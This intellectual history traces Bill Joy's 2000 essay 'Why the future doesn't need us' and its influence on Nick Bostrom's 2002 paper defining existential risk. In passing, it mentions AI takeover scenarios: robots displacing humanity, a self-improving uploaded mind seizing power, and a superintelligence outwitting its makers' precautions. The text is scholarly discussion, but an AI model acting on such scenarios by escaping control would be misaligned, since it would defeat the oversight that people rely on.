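# The influence of Bill Joy's 2000 Wired essay on early existential-risk scholarship

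## What did Joy's essay say, and how much of it was new?

*Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay by the American computer scientist Bill Joy, appeared in the April 2000 issue of the technology magazine *Wired*. Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, argued that research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could end the human species, and that scientists should give up some of that research.

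Over the next three years the end of humanity became a subject of study. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an "existential risk" as one that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees published a book on whether civilization would survive the century. In the same period, stated aims appeared from the first organizations concerned with the "singularity", the expected point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes technological change too fast or strange to predict. Joy's essay came before this work, but the order of events alone doesn't show that he started it. He took most of his dangers from books that had been on sale for years, and Bostrom, Rees and the founders of those organizations could read the same books. Joy's influence on them therefore depends on how much of the essay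 was his own.

### A conversation in a hotel bar

Joy traced his worry to the autumn of 1998, when he and Ray Kurzweil, the inventor of the first reading machine for the blind, both spoke at a technology conference called Telecosm. They met afterwards in the hotel bar, where Joy was sitting with the philosopher John Searle. Kurzweil said that technological progress would accelerate and that people would turn into robots or fuse with them. Searle answered that this couldn't happen, because robots couldn't be conscious. Joy had heard such talk before and thought of it as science fiction, but now it came from an engineer whose record he respected. Kurzweil gave him part of a preprint of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which forecast near-immortality through robotics, and Joy came away sure that Kurzweil was understating the chance of a bad outcome.

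One passage in the book troubled Joy more than the rest. It supposes that machines come to do everything better than people can, and describes two possible outcomes. In one, people hand over more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until society is so complex and dependent that switching them off would amount to suicide. In the other, a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anyone else's labor. It might exterminate the rest of humanity if it were ruthless, or keep them much like domestic animals if it were kind. The reader learns only on the next page that the passage is by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people over 17 years and gravely injured a friend of Joy's, the computer scientist David Gelernter. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but admitted, with evident discomfort, that he saw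 some merit in the reasoning.

Joy began handing the book to friends and watching their reactions when they learned who had written the passage. He flew to Los Angeles to show it to Danny Hillis, co-founder of the supercomputer company Thinking Machines, who replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them.

Technical news in the summer of 1999 probably influenced the essay as much as the conversation in the hotel bar. The physicist Brosl Hasslacher told Joy that molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit elements, had become practical. Until then Joy had expected Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips, to run into physical limits around 2010, and physicists had persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon. Now he expected another 30 years of improvement, and by 2030 machines a million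 times as powerful as existing personal computers. He thought that would be enough to achieve what Kurzweil and others had imagined, and he no longer believed that the dangers he had read about were far off.

### The argument, step by step

Joy began with self-replication, which he saw as common to all three fields. Engineered organisms, robots and nanoscale machines can copy themselves, or might one day be able to, so a single one that escapes can become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Joy had spent 25 years working on computer networks, where a message that copies itself out of control can at worst take down a machine or a network. He reasoned that the same failure in the physical world would do physical damage. He abbreviated genetics, nanotechnology and robotics as GNR and contrasted them with NBC, the nuclear, biological and chemical technologies behind the weapons of the twentieth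 century.

Joy described a different catastrophe for each field. In genetics, it is an engineered plague released by an army, a terrorist or a careless laboratory. In robotics, it is a successor species. Joy thought that once an intelligent robot existed, it would be a small step to robots that make improved copies of themselves. He suspected that people who tried to join the robots by transferring their minds into machines would no longer be human in any sense we understand. In nanotechnology, it is "gray goo". The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed molecular nanotechnology, which would build objects atom by atom with tiny machines, some of which could copy themselves. In the gray goo scenario, these self-copying machines escape control and consume the biosphere. Joy noted that this could start with a simple laboratory accident.

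Joy also argued that GNR technologies would put mass harm within reach of small groups or even one person. Building a nuclear weapon took rare raw materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programs tended to need large-scale activity. GNR technologies would need neither large facilities nor rare materials, only knowledge, so Joy called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He again used Kaczynski as an example, remarking that we are lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

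Joy also distinguishes the technologies by who controls them. Governments developed the NBC technologies, largely for military ends and in their own laboratories. Companies develop GNR technologies for profit and under pressure from competitors, and nobody makes money by publicizing the dangers. Each advance is small and sensible on its own, but together they add up to an enormous power that nobody decided to create. Joy uses the Manhattan Project to show that research can continue after the original reason for it is gone. The physicists at Los Alamos set out to build an atomic bomb because they feared that Hitler would get one, but they kept going after Germany surrendered. They went ahead with the first test even though an early calculation by Edward Teller had raised the possibility that it would set fire to the atmosphere; a revised calculation put the danger at three in a million. In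 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, but the United Nations never adopted it. By 1955 both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs that aircraft could deliver.

After arguing that the danger is real and that nobody is in control, Joy considers two ways out. The first is to leave Earth on von Neumann probes, which replicate as they travel from star to star, so this plan would also depend on self-replicating machines. He objects that somebody would have to answer for the billions left behind, and that we would probably take our troubles with us. The second is to build technical defenses. Drexler had proposed an "active shield" of nanomachines that would act as a kind of immune system for the biosphere and hunt down dangerous replicators. Joy replies that nothing could prevent such a system from developing an autoimmune disorder and attacking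 the biosphere. He also recalls the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan-era plan for a missile shield, which the writer Arthur C. Clarke had judged to be nonsense as a defense for a whole nation.

Joy's conclusion depends on his case against shields, which is the least supported step in the essay. He rejects the nanotechnological shield in a sentence and a footnote. For genetics and robotics, he simply asserts that similar difficulties apply and that the side effects of any shield would be at least as dangerous as the threat. It's hard to see why that should be true of vaccines, for example. If shields might work, stopping research is one policy among several, whereas Joy concludes that it is the only realistic alternative.

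That alternative is relinquishment, which means limiting development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Joy's model is the American decision to abandon biological weapons, unilaterally and without preconditions. As he tells it, the government realized that such weapons would be hard to create but easy to copy, so inventing them would arm the country's enemies. International conventions on biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) followed. Joy wanted a similar verification system for GNR on an unprecedented scale, covering computer networks as well as physical sites, with new protections for intellectual property so that companies could accept inspections. He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle on violations, even at great personal sacrifice.

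Joy acknowledged that verification gets harder as forbidden work becomes harder to distinguish from legitimate work, and that GNR technologies do not divide neatly into military and commercial uses. This concession weakens his precedent, because a government can close a weapons program without closing an industry, but Joy was asking for limits on research that industry wanted. He never listed the lines of research that should stop. The first reactions focused on the practical problem. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us*, a generally admiring notice in a British technology publication, found the proposed verification regime not very practical. Markoff (2000) reported on the day the magazine went on sale that Joy himself, in an interview, doubted whether anyone could rein in such advances in the commercial world.

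### Where the dangers came from

Joy names his sources and quotes them at length, so for most steps of the argument readers can check the book he was reading and see what he kept.

Nanotechnology, gray goo and active shields all come from Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986). Joy had read it in the mid-1980s and remembered it as a cheerful book. In 1989 he told the first conference of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded to prepare society for nanotechnology, that scientists could not do their work and ignore the ethical issues. Rereading the book a decade later, he was dismayed at how little he remembered of its long section on dangers. In the passage he quotes, Drexler imagines tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" that spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. Joy mentions *Unbounding the Future*, a later book that Drexler co-wrote, mainly for its promises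 of cheap solar power and cures for cancer, but its chapter *Policy and Prospects* also warns of engines of destruction able to devastate the world as thoroughly as a nuclear war.

The underlying fear is much older than Drexler. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, lists writers in every decade from the 1910s onward who feared that self-replicating machines might get out of control or displace living things. Those early examples predate Kurt Vonnegut's *Cat's Cradle*, which Joy mentions in a note. Markoff had credited Vonnegut with the first such calamity, the novel's "ice-nine" that freezes the oceans. The phrase "grey goo" goes back to Drexler in 1986, according to World Wide Words' *Grey goo*, a note on the term's history that includes Joy as a writer who had taken up the idea. Drexler later moved away from the idea. *Nanotechnology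 pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reported that he published a paper in June of that year arguing that large-scale molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines.

*Engines of Creation* contains more of Joy's argument than his quotations suggest. In the twelfth chapter, Drexler asks whether people could stop the race toward nanotechnology and artificial intelligence. Individual researchers could refrain, but others would continue the work. A country could ban the research, but it would then hand the lead to another power, quite possibly a more repressive one. Drexler finds a verifiable worldwide ban more promising but thinks it would fail too. Nuclear weapons can in principle be defined and prohibited because they require isotopes of rare metals, which makes them distinct from other activities. But biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, as ordinary computing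 does to AI, so there is no natural stopping point. Replicators are also microscopic and software is intangible, so Drexler asks how anyone could be sure that "some hacker in a basement" wasn't close to a breakthrough. He dismisses enforcing a ban by conquest as unsafe, and doubts that the conqueror would suppress its own research.

This is very close to Joy's "knowledge-enabled mass destruction," fourteen years earlier. Drexler had already drawn the contrast with rare nuclear materials and described the threat from a lone individual. But he concluded from these facts that a ban could not work, while Joy concluded that only a ban would do. Both inferences have some merit, because if a weapon needs only knowledge, controlling knowledge is the only control left and also the hardest to enforce. A speaker at *Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100*, a symposium on the same questions,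 drew Drexler's conclusion from Joy's premise, holding that technologies which require no special materials are practically impossible to stop. Joy called some of Drexler's safeguards naive, but he neither answered nor mentioned Drexler's case against suppression.

Joy also passed quickly over Drexler's case for shields. Drexler argued that defenders generally have advantages such as prepared positions, stockpiled resources and local knowledge, and that immune systems and police forces show defense succeeding against attackers of broadly the same kind. He added that whoever first had automated engineering could put the equivalent of a million years of design work into a shield before any rival caught up. This makes the very large assumption that a single power would be well ahead of everyone else and would use its lead cautiously. Joy could have challenged that assumption, but his worry about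 autoimmunity does not address it. The two men fundamentally disagreed about whether anyone could build a trustworthy defense before the threat arrived.

For robotics, Joy relied on the book *Robot* by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In the extract Joy quotes, Moravec compares humans to the marsupials of South America. More efficient mammals from the north displaced them within a few thousand years of the two continents joining. In Moravec's scenario, robots would displace humans through economic competition, without malice. Robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, raising prices until biological people could no longer afford to live. Taxes on the robots could delay this, perhaps for a long while.

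Moravec had been publishing this forecast for years. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) already has a section titled "The Short Run", as does the extract that Joy prints. It describes human voters living on taxes from robot industries and binding those industries with an elaborate version of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. It also warns that a person converted into an extensible robot could become seriously dangerous, and proposes requiring anyone who wants such a conversion to leave Earth. *Wired* had carried Moravec's views five years before Joy's essay, in a 1995 interview by Charles Platt. According to Elon University's archive of old predictions, he told Platt that by 2040 there would be no job that people could do better than robots. Another entry in the archive records his remark that he did not expect humanity to last long under the conditions he foresaw.

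Joy changed the attitude toward machines replacing humans. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, Moravec grants that robots could displace us from existence, but explains that this alarms him less than it does many people because he regards the machines as our progeny. Joy accepted the forecast but rejected that consolation, writing that the robots would in no sense be our children.

Kurzweil prompted Joy's essay and supplied the Kaczynski passage and much of the sense of urgency. The 2030 date is harder to attribute. Joy worked it out from molecular electronics and Moore's law, but in 1993 Moravec had already placed robots with human-level computing power between 2030 and 2040. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist whom Joy does not name, had predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years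 and that the human era would end shortly after. Vinge also asked, much as Joy later did, whether such progress was avoidable and, if it wasn't, whether people could guide events so as to survive.

Joy took from the astronomer Carl Sagan's *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) the idea that humanity's situation may also arise on many other planets. A species discovers science, gains the power to save and take lives on an unprecedented scale, and either gets through its "time of perils" or destroys itself. In the passage Joy quotes, the survivors are those who "place limits on what may and what must not be done", so even the general idea that survival requires restraint has a named source in the essay.

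Joy took his estimate of extinction risk from the philosopher John Leslie, whose *The End of the World* (1996) was a full academic study of human extinction. He cites Leslie for a risk of at least 30 percent but gives no time span, which makes the figure hard to use. He also cites Kurzweil's estimate of a better than even chance of "making it through", and observes that neither figure includes the many horrid outcomes that fall short of extinction. In a note, Joy explains the physicist Brandon Carter's doomsday argument, which Leslie defended. According to this argument, we should be reluctant to believe that we are among the very earliest of all the humans who will ever live, which gives us some reason to expect that humanity won't last many more centuries. The argument is a reason to raise whatever estimate we reach by examining particular dangers, but it doesn't provide a probability of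 extinction by itself.

Only genetics lacks a source of this kind. Joy's main concern there is an engineered plague, and for that he points to a novel, Frank Herbert's *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist takes revenge for the murder of his family. His other biological references, to drug-resistant microbes and genetically modified crops, concern different problems.

### What was left for Joy to add

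Only three things in Joy's essay were new. First, it treated genetics, nanotechnology and robotics as one problem with one cause. Drexler had already discussed nanotechnology and AI together, and Moravec had written about robots, but Joy added biology, gave the group an abbreviation, and argued that self-replication and easy access made all three dangerous in the same way. Second, Joy named knowledge-enabled mass destruction and made it central to his case, whereas Drexler had mentioned the same idea in passing as an obstacle to arms control. Third, Joy demanded that work on these technologies stop. His sources had mostly wanted to manage the transition (Drexler) or welcome it (Moravec and Kurzweil).

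The last thing that set the essay apart was its author. Joy had written much of Berkeley Unix while a graduate student, had helped design Sun's microprocessors, and had worked on the Java programming language. Karin (2000), who directed a supercomputing partnership, pointed out that Joy had also co-chaired the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee, and noted the "buzz" around the article, Joy's appearances at Aspen Institute forums and an interview on CNN. Markoff wrote that such warnings were not new, but that they had typically come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream, while people in the computer industry were almost always more optimistic. He quoted one such optimist, Nathan Myhrvold, then on leave as chief technology officer of Microsoft, who said that people had made apocalyptic predictions for as long as there had been technology, usually by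 insisting that the next generation of it was really different.

Joy's standing got him a hearing that his sources had not had outside their own circles, but it did not make him an authority on the science. He was not a geneticist or roboticist, he described himself as a generalist, and he had reversed his view of nanotechnology twice in about ten years, depending on which physicists he had talked to. His standing also gave his critics something to attack. According to The Register, sensationalists, and perhaps Sun's business rivals, had already seized on the quotation from Kaczynski. Later writers on existential risk would have their own reasons to handle that passage with care.

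Joy knew that people would call his warnings old hat, because some already had. When he pressed colleagues on the dangers, they told him that universities were full of bioethicists who studied such things all day, and that experts had written about them before. Joy did not dispute this, but he asked whether that writing had reached people and whether its existence was any reason to discount the danger. "Knowing is not a rationale for not acting," he wrote. This defense seems right, since a warning needn't be original to be worth repeating. But for anyone tracing the essay's influence, it also amounts to an admission that others had identified most of the dangers he described.

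### How to tell influence from resemblance

If a book from 2003 warned about gray goo, that would be very weak evidence that its author drew on Joy. Gray goo had already appeared in *Engines of Creation* in 1986, and almost anyone writing about the dangers of nanotechnology after that would have mentioned it. To use invented numbers, an author who drew on Joy might mention gray goo 90 percent of the time, and an author who had never seen the essay 85 percent of the time. Someone who initially thought the two cases equally likely should then raise the probability that the author drew on Joy from 50 percent to about 51 percent after finding gray goo in the book.

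Distinctive content can be strong evidence that a book drew on Joy's essay, but its absence is only weak evidence against it. Perhaps one in five authors who drew on Joy would use the phrase "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", compared with one in 500 of those who had not. If the probability that the book's author drew on Joy starts at 50 percent, finding the phrase raises it to about 99 percent. Not finding it lowers the probability only to about 44 percent, since most people who borrow from an essay don't borrow its jargon.

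Four tests of influence follow from this. An explicit citation or acknowledgement is the best evidence, though an author may cite a work for one small point and take nothing else from it. Dates can only rule influence out. The magazine went on sale on March 13, 2000, so a text finished before then is unlikely to draw on Joy unless its author had attended one of the two Aspen Institute events where he had already raised these issues. Content that appears in Joy but not in his sources is good evidence. Examples are the grouping of three fields as GNR, the phrase about knowledge, the autoimmune objection to shields, and the use of the biological weapons ban as a model for civilian research. The last test is whether an author was responding to Joy, since rejecting a proposal is a way of being influenced by it. Several early writers argued against relinquishment, but Drexler had already argued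 in 1986 against suppressing research, so a general argument of that kind that neither mentions Joy nor uses his wording could be a continuation of Drexler's.

The tests probably miss some of the essay's influence. Much of Joy's contribution was to draw attention to these dangers, which leaves little trace in later writing. Someone who first heard of them through *Wired*, then read Drexler and Leslie and cited only those two, would look the same in the tests as someone who had never read the magazine.

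## What does Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper take from the essay?

Bostrom names Joy three times in *Existential Risks*, the paper that defined the term: in a note, in the reference list and in the acknowledgements. So he certainly knew the essay, but it is harder to tell whether he built on it, because he also cited several of the books that Joy had used and had been writing about human extinction since 1997.

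Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, was teaching at Yale when his paper came out in March 2002 in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. The journal had grown out of transhumanism, the movement that favors using technology to extend human abilities and lifespan. Bostrom (2005) writes in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* that he and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, partly to make the movement more academically respectable. He therefore hoped for much of the technological change that Joy feared.

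### The category and its four classes

Bostrom measures a risk by its scope (how many people it affects), its intensity (how badly it affects each of them) and its probability. He plots scope, which can be personal, local or global, against intensity, which can be endurable or terminal, on a grid with six boxes. His personal examples are a stolen car (endurable) and death (terminal), and his local examples are a recession in one country (endurable) and a genocide (terminal). Thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. The box for global, terminal risks contains only an X, and Bostrom calls these risks existential.

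Bostrom uses "terminal" to cover more than death. He counts severe permanent brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence as terminal for an individual, because they radically reduce the person's potential to live the life they aspire to. His definition of existential risk applies the same idea to humanity, so it includes a permanent and drastic loss of potential as well as annihilation. A Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years would be horrible but not existential, because humanity could recover, and the same is true of a nuclear war confined to India and Pakistan.

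Bostrom sorts existential disasters into four classes, with names inspired by T. S. Eliot's lines about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper" and by the title of a book on general relativity.

- In a **bang**, intelligent life goes extinct in a fairly sudden accident or act of destruction.
- In a **crunch**, human life goes on but never develops into "posthumanity", Bostrom's word for a society of technologically enhanced beings with much greater capacities and longer lives. Exhausted resources could cause this, and so could a world government that stopped technological progress.
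- In a **shriek**, some form of posthumanity arrives, but a very narrow and poor one. Someone might copy a human mind into a computer, for example, and the copy might then improve itself, take power and arrange the world to suit its own preferences.
- In a **whimper**, a posthuman civilization arises and then gradually and irrevocably loses what we value, perhaps through evolutionary competition.

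Bostrom lists eleven kinds of bang, roughly in order of probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology comes first, nuclear war second, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we may be living in third. A badly programmed superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human in nearly every field, comes fourth, and a genetically engineered pathogen fifth. Accidental gray goo is only sixth, since careful engineers could avoid self-replication altogether or make the machines depend on a chemical that doesn't occur in the wild. Asteroids and comets are tenth.

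Bostrom thinks crunches are much less likely than bangs but gives shrieks a substantial probability. He writes that it would be "misguided" to put the overall chance of an existential disaster below 25 percent, and that the best estimate may be considerably higher. He calls this his subjective opinion and gives no derivation or time period for the figure. In a 2006 talk, according to IEET's *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007), he mentioned it along with other people's estimates and said that all such numbers were to some extent "grabbed from a hat".

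### The three mentions of Joy

Bostrom comments on Joy only in note 8, at the head of the list of bangs. He first sends readers to the opening chapters of John Leslie's "excellent book", *The End of the World*, for more detailed discussion. He then mentions a *Discover* magazine article on twenty ways the world could end, which he says treats some of the scenarios briefly. He adds that the recent controversy around Joy's article "also drew attention to some of these issues". Bostrom therefore credits the controversy, rather than the article itself, with publicizing the issues, and he refers readers to Leslie for analysis.

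Six months after the essay appeared, Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, still called it a "controversial cover story". That same month, at a technology conference in Maine, Joy compared the future to a flight on which every passenger has a button that can crash the plane, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Our changing face* (2000) reported. Bostrom presented his work on extinction about six months later, when many people interested in the subject would have known Joy's name.

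The essay is number 21 in a list of 104 references, and Bostrom cites it only in note 8. He cites Leslie's book and Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in six places each.

In the acknowledgements, Bostrom first thanks people for comments, including Leslie, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas and Mark Gubrud, who had written on nanotechnology and international security. All three are also among his sources. He then says that the paper benefited from "discussions with" six others, including Joy and the philosophers Peter Singer and Keith DeRose. The wording suggests that Joy talked with Bostrom about the subject, though not necessarily that he read a draft. There seems to be no public record of any such conversation.

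Joy and Bostrom could have met through Drexler's Foresight Institute, though nothing places them at the same gathering. Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Foresight/IMM Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) lists Joy among that year's attendees. Bostrom gave the first version of his paper at the next spring's gathering, in Palo Alto on April 20–22, 2001. Future of Humanity Institute's *Bangs, Whimpers, Shrieks, and Crunches* (2015), a listing by the Oxford center that Bostrom later directed, records the talk's title, which continued "How Things Could Go Horribly Wrong", so the paper's four classes already existed by then. He spoke in a side meeting of a special interest group, and the Foresight Institute's main schedule (2001) lists neither his session nor Joy.

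Bostrom announced the written version soon afterwards in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, a notice on Foresight's website. He suggested that the paper might become a white paper for the institute and said that he had given particular attention to destructive uses of nanotechnology. On May 12, Bostrom (2001) posted the abstract of *Existential Risks* to an online list and mentioned that he would present the paper again in Berlin. He named Joy in neither announcement, but this means little because both were short. Both the posted and published abstracts single out nanotechnology and machine intelligence and leave out genetics. This may mean slightly more, since an author who had adopted Joy's grouping of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would probably have named all three.

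### Bostrom on extinction before April 2000

The best evidence that Joy's essay did not influence Bostrom heavily is a paper that Bostrom wrote before Joy had published anything on the subject. Bostrom (1997), in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, proposed a new kind of philosophy aimed at prediction and used human extinction as one of his main examples. The text is dated April 9, 1997, with a last revision on September 19, 1998. Joy traced his own worry to the autumn of 1998. He gave a short version of his argument in an October 1999 talk, printed as Joy's *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000), and *Wired* then published an expanded version.

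Bostrom already describes gray goo in the 1997 paper. He writes that self-replicating nanomachines might act as "superior enzymes and catalysts" and transform the biosphere until all organic life is extinct. He considers military use an even greater threat than accidents, and adds the risks of terrorism and of "empowered mad individuals". In the 2002 paper he again ranks deliberate misuse above accidents.

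Joy wrote in *Wired* of a "surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". Bostrom had used a similar phrase at least eighteen months before the essay appeared, so its use in his 2002 paper is not good evidence of borrowing. Nothing suggests that Joy had read Bostrom either. Two people thinking about Drexler's machines in the late 1990s could easily have reached the same worry and described it in similar words.

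Bostrom drew one of his arguments about extinction from the apparent absence of aliens. If life is common, and if civilizations like ours usually learn to build self-copying space probes, some of those probes should have arrived here by now. Since we see none, at least one step between a habitable planet and a spreading civilization must be extremely unlikely. The economist Robin Hanson called that step the Great Filter. It might be in our past, as a rare leap of evolution, or just ahead of us. Bostrom suggested that strong nanotechnology might lead practically any civilization that invents it to destroy itself, and that the same might be true of other powerful technologies. Joy took a similar idea from Carl Sagan, but Bostrom took his from Hanson and used it for a different purpose, to estimate humanity's chances from the lack of any sign of aliens.

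The 1997 paper also has a long passage on the doomsday argument, which Joy mentioned in a note. Bostrom explains it with two urns, one holding ten numbered balls and the other a million. Someone draws a ball without knowing which urn it came from, and it is number 7. If the two urns were equally likely beforehand, the chance that the ball came from the ten-ball urn rises to 99.999 percent. Leslie reasoned the same way about people. Each of us is roughly the sixty-billionth human, and a rank that low is more likely if 100 billion people will ever live than if many trillion will. Bostrom was unsure at the time whether the argument worked.

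Bostrom gave better than even odds that someone would create superintelligence within 40 years, and asked whether its makers could program it to be good and whether it could outwit their precautions. He cited Drexler, Leslie and Moravec, so he did not need Joy to introduce him to their work.

### The ideas that both texts contain

The two texts still overlap a good deal. The table shows where each shared idea appears and which source Bostrom names for it. Three of these sources have not come up yet. Freitas had written a paper on how fast replicators could consume the biosphere. The US National Intelligence Council had published *Global Trends 2015*, a forecast prepared with outside experts. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice had accidentally produced a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones.

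| Shared idea | Place in Joy's essay | Place in Bostrom's paper | Source Bostrom cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicators could destroy the biosphere | Discussion of nanotechnology, quoting Drexler | Sections 4.1 and 4.6 | Drexler, Freitas and others |
| Destruction is the easier thing to build | Same discussion: destructive uses are easier to create than constructive ones | Sections 4.1 and 9.3: a destructive replicator is easier to develop than a defense | Drexler for the idea of a shield; none for the comparison |
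| No need for rare materials or large plants | Contrast between GNR and twentieth-century weapons | Sections 4.1 and 9.4 | Drexler in 4.1; none in 9.4 |
| Engineered pathogens | Discussion of genetics, with the novel *The White Plague* | Section 4.5 | The intelligence report and accounts of the mousepox experiment |
| Lone attackers | Knowledge-enabled mass destruction; the remark about Kaczynski as a molecular biologist | Sections 4.1, 4.5 and 9.3 | The intelligence report for pathogens; none for nanotechnology |
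| No learning by trial and error | Drexler's warning that we cannot afford certain accidents | Section 2 | None |
| The first atomic test | Account of the Manhattan Project | Sections 2 and 4.8 | None |
| The doomsday argument | A note, citing Leslie | Section 8.3 | Leslie and Bostrom's own papers |

Bostrom never cites Joy for any of these points. The gaps in the last column deserve a closer look because any unacknowledged borrowing would most likely be there.

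The first atomic test is the most promising of the possible borrowings. Both men mention the physicists' fear that the bomb would set fire to the atmosphere, and Bostrom gives no source. But histories of the bomb had told the story for decades, and the two men use it differently. Joy stresses that the physicists went ahead anyway. Bostrom uses the test to show that a risk can be real for decision-makers even if the disaster later turns out to have been physically impossible, because they have to act on what they know at the time. He also leaves out Joy's figure of three in a million for the odds of that disaster. In another note he quotes President Kennedy's odds of nuclear war and a gloomy forecast by the mathematician John von Neumann, so he plainly liked such numbers. If he had been working from Joy's account, he would probably have used this one too.

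The closest match in wording is about materials. Joy wrote that the new technologies would not need large facilities or rare raw materials, and Bostrom, in the part of his paper on policy, refers to technologies that "do not rely on rare materials or large manufacturing plants". He gives no citation there, but earlier in the paper he makes the same contrast with nuclear weapons and credits Drexler, who had written in 1986 that devastating the Earth with bombs would take "masses of exotic hardware and rare isotopes". The later sentence probably repeats his own earlier point.

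Joy comes closest to discussing trial and error in a sentence he quotes from Drexler, and Bostrom says much more about it. He argues that people learned to handle earthquakes, droughts, epidemics and wars by living through many of them, and that this method fails for a disaster that leaves nobody to learn. Societies would have to anticipate new threats and bear the costs of preventing them before seeing any example. He also doubts that our fears are well calibrated to dangers of this size or that existing institutions can cope with them.

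Bostrom improves on Joy most clearly in his treatment of pathogens. Joy's only source on deliberate attack was a novel, *The White Plague*, whereas Bostrom had an intelligence assessment and a laboratory result on mousepox, which *New Scientist* reported in January 2001, nine months after Joy's essay. The mousepox result worried him mainly because the researchers had quickly published it in the open literature. Elsewhere in the paper, he warns that novels and films make dramatic scenarios seem more plausible than they are. He doesn't direct this warning at Joy, but it is a fair criticism of anyone who relies on a novel for evidence.

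Both texts also cite an obscure 1989 paper by David Forrest on regulating the development of nanotechnology. Joy cited it for the argument that liability law could not control the risk, because no developer could pay for destroying the biosphere. Bostrom lists it as further reading on managing nanotechnology. He might have found it in Joy's notes, but the shared citation is weak evidence of that, because someone preparing a talk for a Foresight Institute gathering would have found the paper on the institute's website without Joy's help. Of the eight works Bostrom lists at that point, six have addresses on that site, and a seventh is a talk from one of the institute's conferences. Forrest's paper was in the same directory of the site as the one by Freitas.

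Joy may also have influenced Bostrom indirectly. Freitas's paper dates from April 2000, the month of Joy's essay, and some of the other works on Bostrom's list are from the following months. If Joy's essay led specialists to write about these dangers and Bostrom then read them, some of Joy's influence reached him through their work.

### What has no counterpart in Joy

Bostrom's main contribution was the category of existential risk, which groups dangers by their outcome. It includes both asteroids and nanomachines built to do harm, although the two have nothing else in common. This let him compare threats and ask which deserved the most effort. The dangers Joy listed had a common cause, self-replicating technology that many people could use. He had no reason to discuss asteroids, because his argument was about research that people could choose not to do.

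Bostrom's treatment of lost potential is also new. Joy had noticed that existing estimates of extinction left out terrible outcomes short of it, but he did not say which of those were comparable to extinction or why. Bostrom puts such outcomes in the same category as extinction if they are permanent and drastic. He explicitly accepts that a comfortable human society that never developed further would therefore be an existential disaster, and he lists "technological arrest" among the crunches. This part of the definition is hard to reconcile with Joy's values, because Joy feared that people who merged with machines would lose their humanity, whereas for Bostrom the loss would be never getting the chance to merge.

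A third difference is that Bostrom considers observation selection effects when estimating risk. These are biases that arise because we can observe only situations in which observers exist. Humanity's long survival, for example, is weaker evidence than it seems that natural disasters rarely destroy a species, because even if most Earth-like planets lost their life early, anyone able to ask the question would live on one of the exceptions. Joy's note on the doomsday argument concerns the same field, but he uses the argument only as a reason for more concern. By 2002 Bostrom had published papers on the argument and concluded that applying it to our actual case was a mistake.

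The simulation argument, which Bostrom was developing in a separate paper at the time, is another indirect way of estimating the odds, and Joy's essay has nothing like it. A posthuman civilization might have enough computing power to simulate enormous numbers of people like its ancestors. If many civilizations did so, simulated minds like ours would greatly outnumber the original ones, and we should think that we are probably simulated. To reject that conclusion, one has to accept either that we are almost certain never to reach the posthuman stage, or that almost no posthuman civilization contains anyone who runs such simulations. Bostrom considers the argument pessimistic because it rules out many of the happier futures.

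Bostrom also offers a rule of thumb for moral action, "maxipok", which is to maximize the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. He contrasts it with maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Some risk of extinction remains whatever we do, so under maximin we would act as though extinction were certain. Bostrom jokes that we should then all start partying. Under maxipok, effort goes to whatever most reduces the chance of disaster, even if that chance never falls to zero. Joy had turned to the Dalai Lama and to a scientists' oath for ethical guidance. The oath might change how researchers behave, but it gives no way to choose between, say, vaccine research and tracking asteroids.

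### A real debt or a courtesy?

The argument that Joy influenced Bostrom rests mostly on timing. In September 1998, extinction was one of several topics that Bostrom thought philosophers should take up. By April 2001, he was giving a whole talk on it, with a definition and a classification. Joy's essay came out between the two and made the subject a public controversy. Bostrom then spoke at a gathering that Joy had attended the year before, put malicious nanotechnology at the top of his list, and at some point talked with Joy. He chose to thank Joy and said that the discussion had helped. A conversation can change what a writer emphasizes, or persuade him that a subject is worth a paper, without adding anything to the references.

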